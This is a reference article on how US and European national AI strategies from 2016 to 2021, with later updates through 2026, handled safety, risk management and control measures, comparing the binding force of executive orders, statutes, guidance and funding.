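# Safety, risk management and control in US and European national AI strategies

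## What a national AI strategy can do about safety

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence (AI), together with the orders, budgets and laws that carry it out. The plan usually covers research funding, computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services, and it addresses possible harms from AI systems in varying detail. Most accounts treat Canada's 2017 plan as the first, although the United States published a federal AI research plan in 2016. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 95 by the end of 2025. In the European Union (EU), 24 of the 27 member states have one, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*.

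Different kinds of government office write these plans. Among those cited in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), France's appeared under its president's name, India's came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and South Korea's came from the Ministry of Science and ICT. The White House published the US plan of July 2025. An office's powers limit what it can promise in its plan. A ministry can spend its own budget and a president can instruct federal agencies, but neither can pass a law alone.

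Faveri and Bhasin counted only documents that deal strictly with AI and cover a whole country, which left out general digital strategies and plans for a single sector. This rule is sensible for counting strategies but a poor guide to safety, because the duties that matter are often in other documents. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, therefore compare "policy portfolios", which include the strategy and the laws, guidance, institutions and budgets around it. The United States, for example, has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Its approach is spread across executive policy, existing agency powers, technical standards, purchasing rules and state laws, so the White House plan alone leaves out most of it.

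### How firmly each instrument binds

Governments can act on AI safety through six main instruments. The table runs from the loosest to the firmest.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of aims | The government, in general terms | Criticism, at most |
| Research funding | Whoever accepts the money | The funder can stop paying |
| Voluntary standard or commitment | Companies that choose to adopt it | Damage to reputation, or nothing |
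| Executive order | Government agencies, and companies where a statute lets the president reach them | The president can overrule or replace officials; companies face whatever penalty the statute allows |
| Procurement rule | Companies that want to sell to the government | They lose the contract |
| Statute with penalties | Everyone the law covers | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |

Most national AI strategies favor broad commitments over binding rules. Of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 68 endorse the ethical use of AI and 71 support national AI research, but fewer than 30 focus on legislation or regulation. The research figure is weak evidence of support for safety, since it covers AI research of any kind and the training of graduate students.

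*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports research funding programmes in 95% of strategies, close to Faveri and Bhasin's figure, but its figure for regulatory frameworks, 75%, differs from theirs. The two studies probably define regulation differently; for example, only one might count a promise to review the law. Such totals are weak evidence that anyone has a binding duty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which maps the spread of strategies, warns that its data show policy intent and not actual progress.

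The order of the table is only a rough guide, because more detailed measures do not always have more legal force. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a binding law but carry no penalty. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, NIST, is voluntary. So are Singapore's frameworks, which give companies a testing and reporting structure but create no penalties and no general right of redress. A government can give such guidance more force by making compliance a condition of selling to the state, but the condition applies only to companies that want the contract.

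A statute can impose only weak obligations. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose that a company has not complied, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Other statutes create a duty but leave the details to later rules, so its exact requirements remain unclear for some time. The last row of the table therefore specifies a statute with penalties.

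### Why an executive order can fall in a day

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president. It has the force of law only where the president relies on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from the research service of Congress, explains why such orders are easy to undo. An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any later president can normally revoke it immediately by signing another, without consulting Congress or the courts.

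Richards follows one such case through four presidents. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

The main US order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation was one of 78 listed in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked orders on Covid-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank.

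Some of what agencies had done under Biden's order remained in place that day. Trump told the heads of two White House councils to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Offices and technical guides that began under an order can therefore outlast it, at least until someone decides what to do with them.

Congress could have given the terms of Executive Order 14110 more protection by writing them into a statute, but it never did. When Congress does this with an order, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia, a later president can no longer cancel the terms by signature and has to follow the procedure in the statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* stressed at the handover from Obama to Trump that a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

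An EU regulation has firmer legal force. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), it is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. Recommendations and opinions are not binding, so much of what EU bodies publish about AI belongs near the top of the table. No single office-holder can withdraw a regulation. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes the usual process, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, where member state governments sit, must then agree on the same text. If they cannot agree on a change, the existing law stays in force.

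The EU AI Act, which sets duties according to risk, went through this process after the Commission proposed postponing some of those duties on 19 November 2025. The European Central Bank and two EU committees gave advisory opinions between March and May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Parliament approved a compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and the change came into force on 27 July.

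That makes 250 days from proposal to law, even though the EU hurried. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the EU separated the amendment from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August. The slower procedure gave companies and critics eight months' warning and a public vote, but it did not stop a majority from delaying the duties.

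### Safety, security and ethics

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that fail, that people misuse, or that act against their makers' intentions. A national strategy can help in several distinct ways.

Safety research aims to understand and prevent such harm. For example, a public grant could fund a university group that studies why chatbots give confident but wrong answers about medicines.

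Risk management is a repeated process of finding, measuring, reducing and monitoring a system's risks. For example, a hospital might test a scan-reading program on its own patients and find that it misses tumours in older people. The hospital would then have a radiologist read older patients' scans as well, and repeat the test every few months, because a software update or a change in the hospital's patients could make the program less safe.

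A control measure is a rule or power that lets people or the state supervise, limit or stop an AI system. Examples include a law that lets a benefits officer overrule an automated refusal and a regulator's power to order a faulty product off the market. Some control measures apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

Control measures tend to depend on safety research and risk management. A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous system still needs a reliable test to identify one. Someone has to invent that test, and a company or agency has to run it regularly. But if a strategy only funds research, nobody has to use what the researchers find.

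AI security is a narrower term that means protecting AI systems from attack and theft, and protecting others from attacks made with AI. It overlaps with safety when people misuse a system, for instance to break into a computer network. Ethics is a separate subject. It concerns whether a use of AI is fair and respects privacy, dignity and rights, even when the system works as intended.

A program that ranks patients in an emergency department shows how safety, security and ethics differ. If it misreads symptoms and leaves someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, that is a safety failure. If an intruder changes the rankings or steals the program, that is a security failure. If the program works as its designers intended, but they chose to put the patients who are cheapest to treat first, the objection is ethical.

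Governments do not always observe these distinctions, and a change of wording can mark a change of policy. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, focused its public mandate on serious security risks. Governments use the language of ethics even more loosely. Of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's set, 68 endorse ethical AI but only 23 include human rights among their goals. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language without substance. A promise of ethical AI therefore does not by itself show that a government has planned for a system that fails.

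### What "development-first" means

A strategy is development-first if its main aim is to build and adopt AI and it adds safety duties only where they would do little to slow this work. This is a matter of degree, because almost every government wants both development and some protection. Of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's set, 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI, so at least 53 do both.

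For this reason, it makes sense to judge the two aims separately. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national strategies, gives each country one rating for its emphasis on development and another for the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management. All the countries in the study present AI as a tool of economic transformation. Nigeria, for example, ties it to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. Risk generally comes second, but attention to safety varies by country, and a single rating would hide that variation.

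A government can also strongly promote both AI development and safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, combines support for industry with legal duties. The EU has the best-known binding AI law, the AI Act, and is seeking €200 billion of public and private investment in AI. In January 2025, Britain accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan for wider AI adoption, and it kept its government testing institute.

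The difference becomes visible when a safety duty would delay a product or add to its cost. A government that keeps the duty anyway is furthest from the development-first end, one that postpones it is closer, and one that drops it is closest. The United States moved a long way toward that end between 2023 and 2025, and the EU moved some way toward it in 2026 when it postponed part of its own law.

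### Four questions for any strategy

Four questions give a quick sense of how much a strategy, or a single provision in it, could do for safety:

1. Does it name a risk?
2. Does it fund an institution?
3. Does it impose a duty?
4. Does it provide for what happens if someone ignores the duty?

A named risk gives testers something to measure. An institution with staff and a budget can do the measuring and can continue after the minister who announced the strategy leaves. The other two questions are whether anyone is legally required to act and whether they face a penalty if they don't. Different documents can answer these questions. A strategy may name the risk, a budget may fund the institution, and a later statute may impose the duty and the fine.

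Like the much longer scoring method of Prabhakar and colleagues, the four questions cover what a government's policies provide on paper but not whether anyone enforces them. Good answers to all four mean that a provision could work, but we need evidence about tests, inspections and penalties to tell whether it did.

"We will promote trustworthy AI" is an invented example of a common type of provision. It identifies no risk, because "trustworthy" describes a hoped-for quality without specifying what might go wrong. It provides no funding and commits only the government, which could "promote" trustworthy AI through anything from a research programme to a conference. A government could therefore keep this promise in full without making any AI system safer. Because the provision sets no definite duty, nobody can breach it or face consequences for doing so. It may still have some use, because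 an official can cite it when asking for money and a member of parliament can ask what became of it.

A second invented provision, "developers must report test results before release", imposes a duty and sets a time for it, but does not answer the other three questions. It does not specify what the tests are for, so a developer could report how fast the model answers and leave out whether it helps people to make weapons. It does not name a recipient, and a report protects nobody unless a qualified person reads it. It also does not specify what happens to a developer who releases the model first and reports later, or never. Its scope is unclear too, because "developers" could mean a company with a billion users or a student with a laptop.

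A provision that answered all four questions would have to be longer. It might require companies that build the most capable models to test whether they can help someone make biological weapons, and to send the results to a public testing institute with its own budget thirty days before release. A company that failed to comply would pay a fine, and the institute could hold back the release until the results arrived. This version would cost public money and could delay a release by up to a month, and a government that puts development first would object to the delay first.

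## Safety as a research goal in the first US plans, 2016 to 2021

In October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office, the White House published two documents on AI by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was a policy report, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was a plan for federal research. In both, the council treated AI safety mainly as a set of unsolved research problems.

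### The policy report of 2016

The policy report drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for comment. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that time and preferred to adapt existing rules. The council similarly advised policymakers to check first whether existing rules already dealt with a risk, and to look for ways to lower the cost of any new rules without making products less safe.

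Some AI products already faced binding controls under older laws. From August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed widespread commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated. It could regulate drones because they are aircraft, but no agency had similar powers over AI software in general.

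The council also considered whether machines might one day exceed human intelligence and escape control, and concluded that this should have little effect on current policy. The two officials who signed the report's cover letter thought it very unlikely that machines would broadly match human intelligence within 20 years. The council's other argument was that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should address existing failures of security, privacy and safety and fund research on the longer-term problems. This is a reasonable argument for research but a weaker one against control measures, because a government that expects such machines soon has less time to wait for the research to mature.

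For systems already in use, the council set a demanding standard: nobody should deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, though the council gave no one the job of checking. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that extensive testing was the best available protection, since even experts could not see why an algorithm behaved as it did. He said developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and build a test for each. To show why such tests were needed, the council described a program that captioned a high percentage of pictures accurately but labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas.

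The report's recommendations were voluntary. It recommended that AI and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering, like those in aviation and bridge-building. It also recommended that companies tell the government about their general progress and whether they were likely to reach major milestones soon.

### Five kinds of safety research

The fourth of the research plan's seven strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The council gave four reasons why this is hard. A system may meet conditions that its designers never considered. If it keeps learning after release, its behaviour may become hard to predict. Programmers may fail to translate what they want into instructions. And people may respond to the system in ways that make it less safe. The council called for investment in five areas.

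The first was explanation. The council wanted researchers to build systems that could explain their results. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, often gives users no reasons for its results, and a doctor needs reasons to justify a diagnosis. Older techniques such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of explicit tests, can show their reasoning but are generally less accurate.

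On trust, the plan called for accurate systems with clear interfaces, and for operators trained well enough to know a system's limits. It noted that people tend to trust a machine if they can see how it works and can take back control of it, as with a car that has manual controls.

Verification checks that a system meets its formal specification, while validation checks that it meets the user's needs. A program might meet a specification for spotting pedestrians in daylight and still fail a driver who needs it at night. The plan highlighted NASA software that detects early signs of machinery faults. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing it on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. This suggests that safety work can pay for itself, although predicting mechanical faults is a much narrower problem than predicting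 what a learning system will do.

On defence against attack, the council highlighted "adversarial machine learning", the study of how attackers can corrupt an AI system. Attackers might contaminate the system's training data, modify its algorithm, or subtly alter an object so that the system misidentifies it, as with a prosthetic that fools facial recognition.

The last area was long-term safety and value alignment, meaning the match between a system's goals and what people want. The council looked ahead to AI that substantially rewrites its own software. It called for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for inferring what users value, and values that a system provably could not alter by modifying itself. These problems, which the 2016 plan covered in two sentences, are still central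 to AI safety.

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, but the plan gives no figure for safety and assigns no research agenda to any agency. Each agency could choose priorities that suited its own mission and budget, and none was required to work on value alignment. The council recommended a framework for coordinating the work and added that new funding programmes "may need to be established".

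### The 2019 update

Donald Trump's first administration kept the plan and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry. None of the nearly 50 public responses it received called for dropping a strategy. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) changed the safety strategy mainly by adding a new introduction, much of it about attacks on AI systems. Researchers now understood better how an attacker could make a system do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal private information from its training data, but they did not yet have good solutions. The council also wanted developers to consider safety throughout a system's life, including after release, and called for tests and containment methods that would keep pace with more powerful systems.

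The update lists three new safety and security programmes. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced two in December 2018, and DARPA, its military counterpart, announced the third in February 2019. All three dealt with attacks on AI systems, so they belong more to AI security than to the wider problem of systems that fail on their own. The update repeats the 2016 passage on long-term safety word for word and lists no new programme for it.

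The update also lists voluntary work on self-driving vehicles. By May 2019, fourteen companies had published safety self-assessments explaining how they would build safety into design and testing. These gave the public more information, but each company was describing its own work. The council deliberately left regulation out of the update. A third edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), kept the eight strategies and added a ninth on international cooperation.

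### Executive Order 13859 and the advice to regulators

*Executive Order 13859* (Trump, 2019), issued on 11 February 2019, was the first presidential order on AI and made American leadership in AI the goal. It required agencies that fund research to prioritize AI, budget accordingly and report their planned spending each year, but provided no new money. Of its six objectives, the closest to safety was that technical standards should minimize vulnerability to attack. The order also directed NIST to plan for federal involvement in standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI.

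Trump gave the White House budget office 180 days to advise regulators on AI in the private sector, but the final advice took 21 months. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by the office's director (Vought, 2020), set out ten principles that covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialized tasks.

Vought told agencies not to "needlessly" hamper AI innovation and growth, and to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard" and so denied society its benefits. He said they should consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Otherwise, they could do nothing or use voluntary frameworks, pilot programmes and waivers from existing rules.

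Under the principle on risk assessment, an agency should make that decision by identifying the risks whose expected costs exceed their expected benefits, and by comparing an AI system with whatever people would use without it. The agency need not reduce every foreseeable risk. If the system lowers the overall risk, the rules should presumably permit it. For example, the 2016 policy report put US road deaths at about one per 100 million vehicle miles, so a self-driving car that caused one death per 150 million miles would pass, even though it would still kill people.

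This is a sensible way to judge a replacement for something familiar, since banning the safer car would lead to more deaths. But an agency needs good data on both sides of the comparison. Fatal crashes are so rare that a manufacturer would have to log an enormous number of miles to show that its car was safer. The method helps even less with new kinds of harm, because without a track record the expected damage is largely a guess. For such cases, Vought told agencies to also evaluate the risks and costs of not using the system.

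In the guidance, Vought accepted that regulation can increase public trust by reducing accidents, and so help an industry grow. He also called targeted schemes for checking products "essential" to flexible regulation. The principle on safety and security was softer, asking agencies to promote safe systems and "encourage" developers to consider safety at every stage, without telling regulators to require tests.

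Feldman (2020), a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, repeated the draft guidance's warning against precaution in a letter to the commission's acting chairman within days of the draft's release that January. *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, from the Brookings think tank, describes the final version as reasoned and nuanced but expresses concern about its long-term effect on regulation.

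Regulators had another 180 days to send the budget office their plans for following the guidance. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that this put the deadline in May 2021, under a new president. In its public response that August, *M-21-06* (2021), the Department of Energy stated only that it had "no information" to provide.

### Executive Order 13960 and the government's own AI

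The budget office's guidance excluded AI that the government uses, which Trump addressed separately in Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. The order set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI should be accurate, safe, secure, understandable and accountable. Agencies also had to monitor their systems and keep a way to override or switch off any that did not perform as intended. This was a control measure, but it did not apply to defence or national security systems.

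The order's most practical requirement was an annual inventory, in which each agency had to list its uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. The agency then had to bring each system into line with the principles or retire it. For example, an agency that used a program to flag suspicious benefit claims would have to list it, and fix or retire it if it kept flagging the wrong people. As with Executive Order 13859, a person harmed by a breach could not sue under the order. Congress wrote the inventory into statute in December 2022.

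### What Congress wrote into law

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. His objections were unrelated to AI. The Initiative Act made leadership in research and in trustworthy AI a legal purpose of the federal government. It also set up a White House coordination office and an advisory committee, and supported a network of research institutes.

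The most important provision for safety was section 5301, which gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework was to include common definitions of terms such as safety, robustness and explainability, and methods for assessing systems and reducing their risks. Congress authorized about $390 million for NIST's AI work over five years, but it still had to provide the money in each year's budget.

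The law therefore required NIST to write the framework, but companies did not have to use it. The assignment was still more durable than anything in the two executive orders because it was in a statute.

### The commission of 2021

Congress had also created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its members included Andrew Moore, who had argued for extensive testing in 2016. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and that China could overtake it within a decade. In its 2017 plan, China had aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

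The commission also recommended much more testing. It wanted the Defense Department to test AI systems throughout their life cycles and NIST to supply and regularly update the standards, measures and tools. It proposed independent testing for national security systems that could affect people in the United States, and risk assessments before agencies used them. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the government to affirm that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

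The commission argued that testing supported competition, because commanders will not use a system they do not trust and Congress will not pay for it. This argument works well for failures that users notice, since operators will soon lose confidence in a targeting system that regularly misidentifies vehicles. It is weaker for rare failures that never appear in exercises and for harm to people other than the user. Then a government in a hurry to beat a rival may have little immediate reason to keep testing. The commission could only advise, and it closed later in 2021.

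### The four questions applied to 2016 to 2021

| Document | Names a risk? | Funds an institution? | Imposes a duty? | Provides for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan, 2016 and 2019 | Yes, in detail | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 13859 | Mainly attacks | No new money | On agencies, to set priorities and file plans | No |
| Guidance of November 2020 | In general terms | No | On regulators, to weigh costs and file plans | Only through review of draft rules |
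| Executive Order 13960 | In general terms | No | On civilian agencies, to list, monitor and fix their AI | Agencies must retire systems they do not fix |
| National AI Initiative Act | In general terms | Authorizes money for NIST and others | On NIST, to write a framework | No penalty |

The research plan described the risks most precisely, but it imposed no requirements. The duties that followed applied to federal agencies, mostly requiring them to plan, report or publish. A company that released an untested AI system in 2021 would not have broken any of these rules, although it might have broken an older law on cars, aircraft or consumer products.

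The only real means of enforcing the November 2020 guidance was the budget office's power to review significant draft rules from most federal regulators and send them back. This review mainly restrained regulation, because it applied only when a regulator proposed a rule. A regulator that proposed a strict safety rule for AI had to justify it despite the guidance's warning against precaution.

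## Ethics, trust and the first European strategies, 2017 to 2021

The first European AI strategies followed the White House plans of 2016 by a year or two, and most gave more space to growth, skills and ethics than to system failures. Governments usually argued that people would use AI only if they trusted it, so high ethical standards would help European companies sell it. Very little money went to technical safety research, such as work on verification or on keeping systems under control. Government-appointed advisory groups did more work on risk. By February 2020, they and the European Commission had produced two different schemes for deciding which uses of AI needed rules.

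### What the national strategies paid for

In May 2017 Finland's economics minister asked a working group how the country could become a leader in applying AI. *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the group's report published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, proposed eight key actions in areas including competitiveness, data, skills and public services. The group also wanted a permanent €100 million increase in innovation funding from 2019, aimed first at applying AI in business and at company-led projects.

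It left ethics and security outside the eight actions, among questions for later. The working group asked whether a machine could learn morals and promised a public discussion of ethics. The document's most concrete safety question appeared in an appendix and came from a member of the public who answered an online survey. The respondent asked whether a fire alarm system could tell residents on the lower floors that all was well while the floors above were evacuating, to prevent a crush on the stairs, and thought that programmers were already making such choices without any law to guide them. Ethics moved up the agenda in June 2018, when *Work in the age of artificial intelligence* (Koski and Husso, 2018) treated it as one of four main themes.

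France gave the subject more thought. Its data protection authority, CNIL, ran a public debate in 2017 that drew about 3,000 people to 45 events, according to its report *Algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The results fed into a six-month mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. In his report to the prime minister, Villani (2018) called for research to open the "black box" of machine learning through models that are easier to explain and interfaces that are easier to understand. He also wanted a body of public experts who could audit algorithms, and assessments of whether a system discriminates.

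President Emmanuel Macron presented the French plan on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion over five years. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report*, the plan included rules to keep AI transparent, explainable and non-discriminatory, and an effort to bring French researchers back from Silicon Valley. Villani's proposals came closer to technical safety research than anything in Finland's eight actions. But explainable systems can still fail, and explainability was only one of the five research areas in the 2016 US plan.

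The Villani mission put French public purchasing at close to €70 billion a year and recommended using it to support European industry. With that much purchasing power, France could also have promoted safety by asking its AI suppliers for test results.

Germany's November 2018 strategy was larger, at €3 billion by 2025. In *AI – a brand for Germany*, the German Federal Government said it hoped to make "AI made in Germany" an international brand for secure applications that serve the common good. The German country report in the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists future competitiveness first among the strategy's goals. Ethics was one of twelve areas that would share the money, according to the website of Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair. The December 2020 update raised the total to €5 billion (Digital Watch, *Germany updates its AI strategy*)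 and again put a competitive AI industry first.

Customers could not easily check the claims behind this brand, because most AI products had no agreed test in 2018. German standards bodies did not publish a roadmap for AI standards until late 2020.

Some smaller states had less to spend but experimented more with ways to check AI systems. In October 2019 Malta's government promised the world's first national certification programme for AI, run by a public body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. It would certify systems as ethical, transparent and socially responsible. Certification was voluntary, so the maker of a poor system could choose not to apply, and a certificate would matter only if customers asked for one.

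Denmark published six ethical principles in its strategy of March 2019 and later passed a law on the related subject of data ethics. From 2021 the law required the largest Danish companies to describe their data ethics policy in their annual reports or explain why they had none. This duty was binding, but it covered only what companies disclosed and set no standard for how well their systems worked.

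The Netherlands adopted an AI action plan in October 2019 that covered economic opportunities and public trust. The firmest control on Dutch algorithms in this period was a court ruling in The Hague in February 2020 that stopped the government from using SyRI. The system combined personal data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind it did not protect privacy well enough under the European Convention on Human Rights, which long predates AI strategies.

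Finland, France and Germany announced headline sums for AI without giving a separate figure for safety research. General grants surely paid for some of this work, since European universities had studied software verification for decades, but nobody can now reconstruct the total. No minister had promised a particular amount, so governments could cut this funding without breaking a commitment. *Mapping regulatory proposals for AI in EU* contrasts the strategies' funding for education, research and development with data protection authorities' demands that AI be under "meaningful control".

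### The Commission asks for strategies

On 10 April 2018, 24 EU member states and Norway agreed to work together on AI. Two weeks later, the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's own strategy. It aimed to increase investment in AI and its use, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework.

The Commission worried that Europe was falling behind. In 2016, private investment in AI was between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with at least €12.1 billion in North America. The Commission raised its own research spending on AI by about 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. It wanted combined investment by the Commission, governments and companies to reach at least €20 billion over those three years and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

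The Commission's approach to safety started from existing law. EU product rules already covered products' intended use and foreseeable misuse, and producers had to pay for damage from a defective product even if they had not been careless. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone.

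The Commission was less sure that these rules suited machines that learn. It noted that advanced robots might act in ways that nobody foresaw when they were switched on. It promised a report by mid-2019 on gaps in the safety and liability rules, which it published in February 2020. It also promised to support research on explainable AI. The Commission thought that self-regulation could provide only "a first set of benchmarks" and that public authorities had to make sure the rules protected people's rights. This left room for a law, but the Commission did not yet propose one.

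In April 2018 the European Commission encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy. In December it published the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which it had prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom already had strategies with their own budgets. The Commission asked the other member states to adopt one by mid-2019, or to add AI to a broader plan.

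The Commission could not order them to do so. It asked each country to state its investment levels and the measures it would take, and left the form and contents to national governments. A country could therefore do what the Commission asked without planning for any kind of AI failure. The indicators the Commission wanted for tracking progress also covered investment and the spread of AI, not accidents or tests.

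The details are in an annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its main sums show the priorities:

| Purpose | EU money |
|---|---|
| Platforms and large pilot projects, 2019 to 2020 | About €390 million |
| Local hubs that help companies to adopt digital technology, 2019 to 2020 | More than €100 million |
| Start-ups in AI and blockchain, 2020 | €100 million |
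| Networks of AI research centres, 2020 | €50 million |
| Test sites for AI products, after 2020 (proposed) | About €1.5 billion |
| Advanced digital skills, after 2020 (proposed) | €700 million |
| Ethics and the regulatory framework | No sum given |

The test sites were mainly intended to help bring products to market, rather than to improve safety. They let companies try mature technology in places such as hospitals and on roads. Such trials can expose dangerous faults before products reach customers. But the operators of a site built to speed up launches have little reason to look for rare failures, and the Commission suggested that some sites could relax legal requirements during trials.

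Some of the money for research centres went to work on trustworthiness. A network called TAILOR, which began in 2020, received about €12 million to combine machine learning with older methods of reasoning that are easier to check. That is less than 1% of the €1.5 billion that the Commission planned to spend on AI over the three years. The figure gives an idea of the scale of European safety research, though it is not a full count.

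### Seven requirements for trustworthy AI

The Commission gave the ethical work to a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who was also leading Finland's AI programme, chaired it. The group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this into seven requirements:

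1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

Only the first two deal mainly with safety and control as this reference defines them, though the others can help. For instance, good records make it easier to find out why a system failed.

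The group described three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can step in at every decision, as when a doctor approves each dose that a program recommends. With a human on the loop, people shape the design and monitor the system while it runs, as when a controller watches a driverless train and can stop it. With a human in command, people oversee the system's wider effects and decide whether and when to use it, as when a hospital board withdraws a program because staff rely on it too heavily.

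The group did not require human involvement in every decision, which it thought was often impossible or undesirable. A spam filter, for example, would be useless if somebody had to approve each deletion. The group proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This rule is sound and remains useful for much more capable systems. But the group did not specify how much extra testing would make up for a given loss of oversight, so two companies could follow the rule and do very different amounts of testing.

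Technical robustness had four parts. Developers should protect a system against attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data. They should have a fallback plan, such as switching to simpler fixed rules or asking a human operator before continuing. The system should be accurate enough for its purpose, and where errors are unavoidable, it should indicate how likely they are. Its results should be reliable in different situations, and other people should be able to reproduce them. A tumour-detection program that works in the hospital where its makers trained it but fails in the next town would not meet this standard.

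The assessment list was meant to put these ideas into practice. Under each of the seven requirements, it contained questions for developers and for organizations that used AI. One question was whether a system had a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation, and whether this handed control to a human. An organization would choose the questions that fitted its system and answer them with its engineers, lawyers and managers. It would then fix any problems they found, but it did not have to send the answers to anyone.

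The group began with a trial version of the list. The Commission planned to collect feedback from summer 2019, and the experts would revise the list in early 2020 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The law firm Freshfields explained in *Building trustworthy AI* that the aim was a framework for every kind of AI. The final list came out in July 2020, with a web version that companies could fill in. It was useful to companies that wanted to find their own mistakes, but others could answer carelessly or not use it at all.

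### Were the guidelines too weak?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, was one of the sharpest critics of the guidelines. On the day they were published, he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that they were vague and short-sighted and ignored long-term risks. He objected that only four of the 52 members were ethicists and that industry was heavily represented. He accused companies of ethics washing, by which he meant using ethical debate to delay or prevent real regulation.

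Metzinger's most specific complaint was that the group had removed the "red lines", a list he had worked on of AI uses that Europe should never allow. The list included autonomous weapons that kill, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. Other members wanted the term taken out, and the final text describes some of these uses only as "critical concerns". The change mattered because compliance is easier to check when a use is prohibited.

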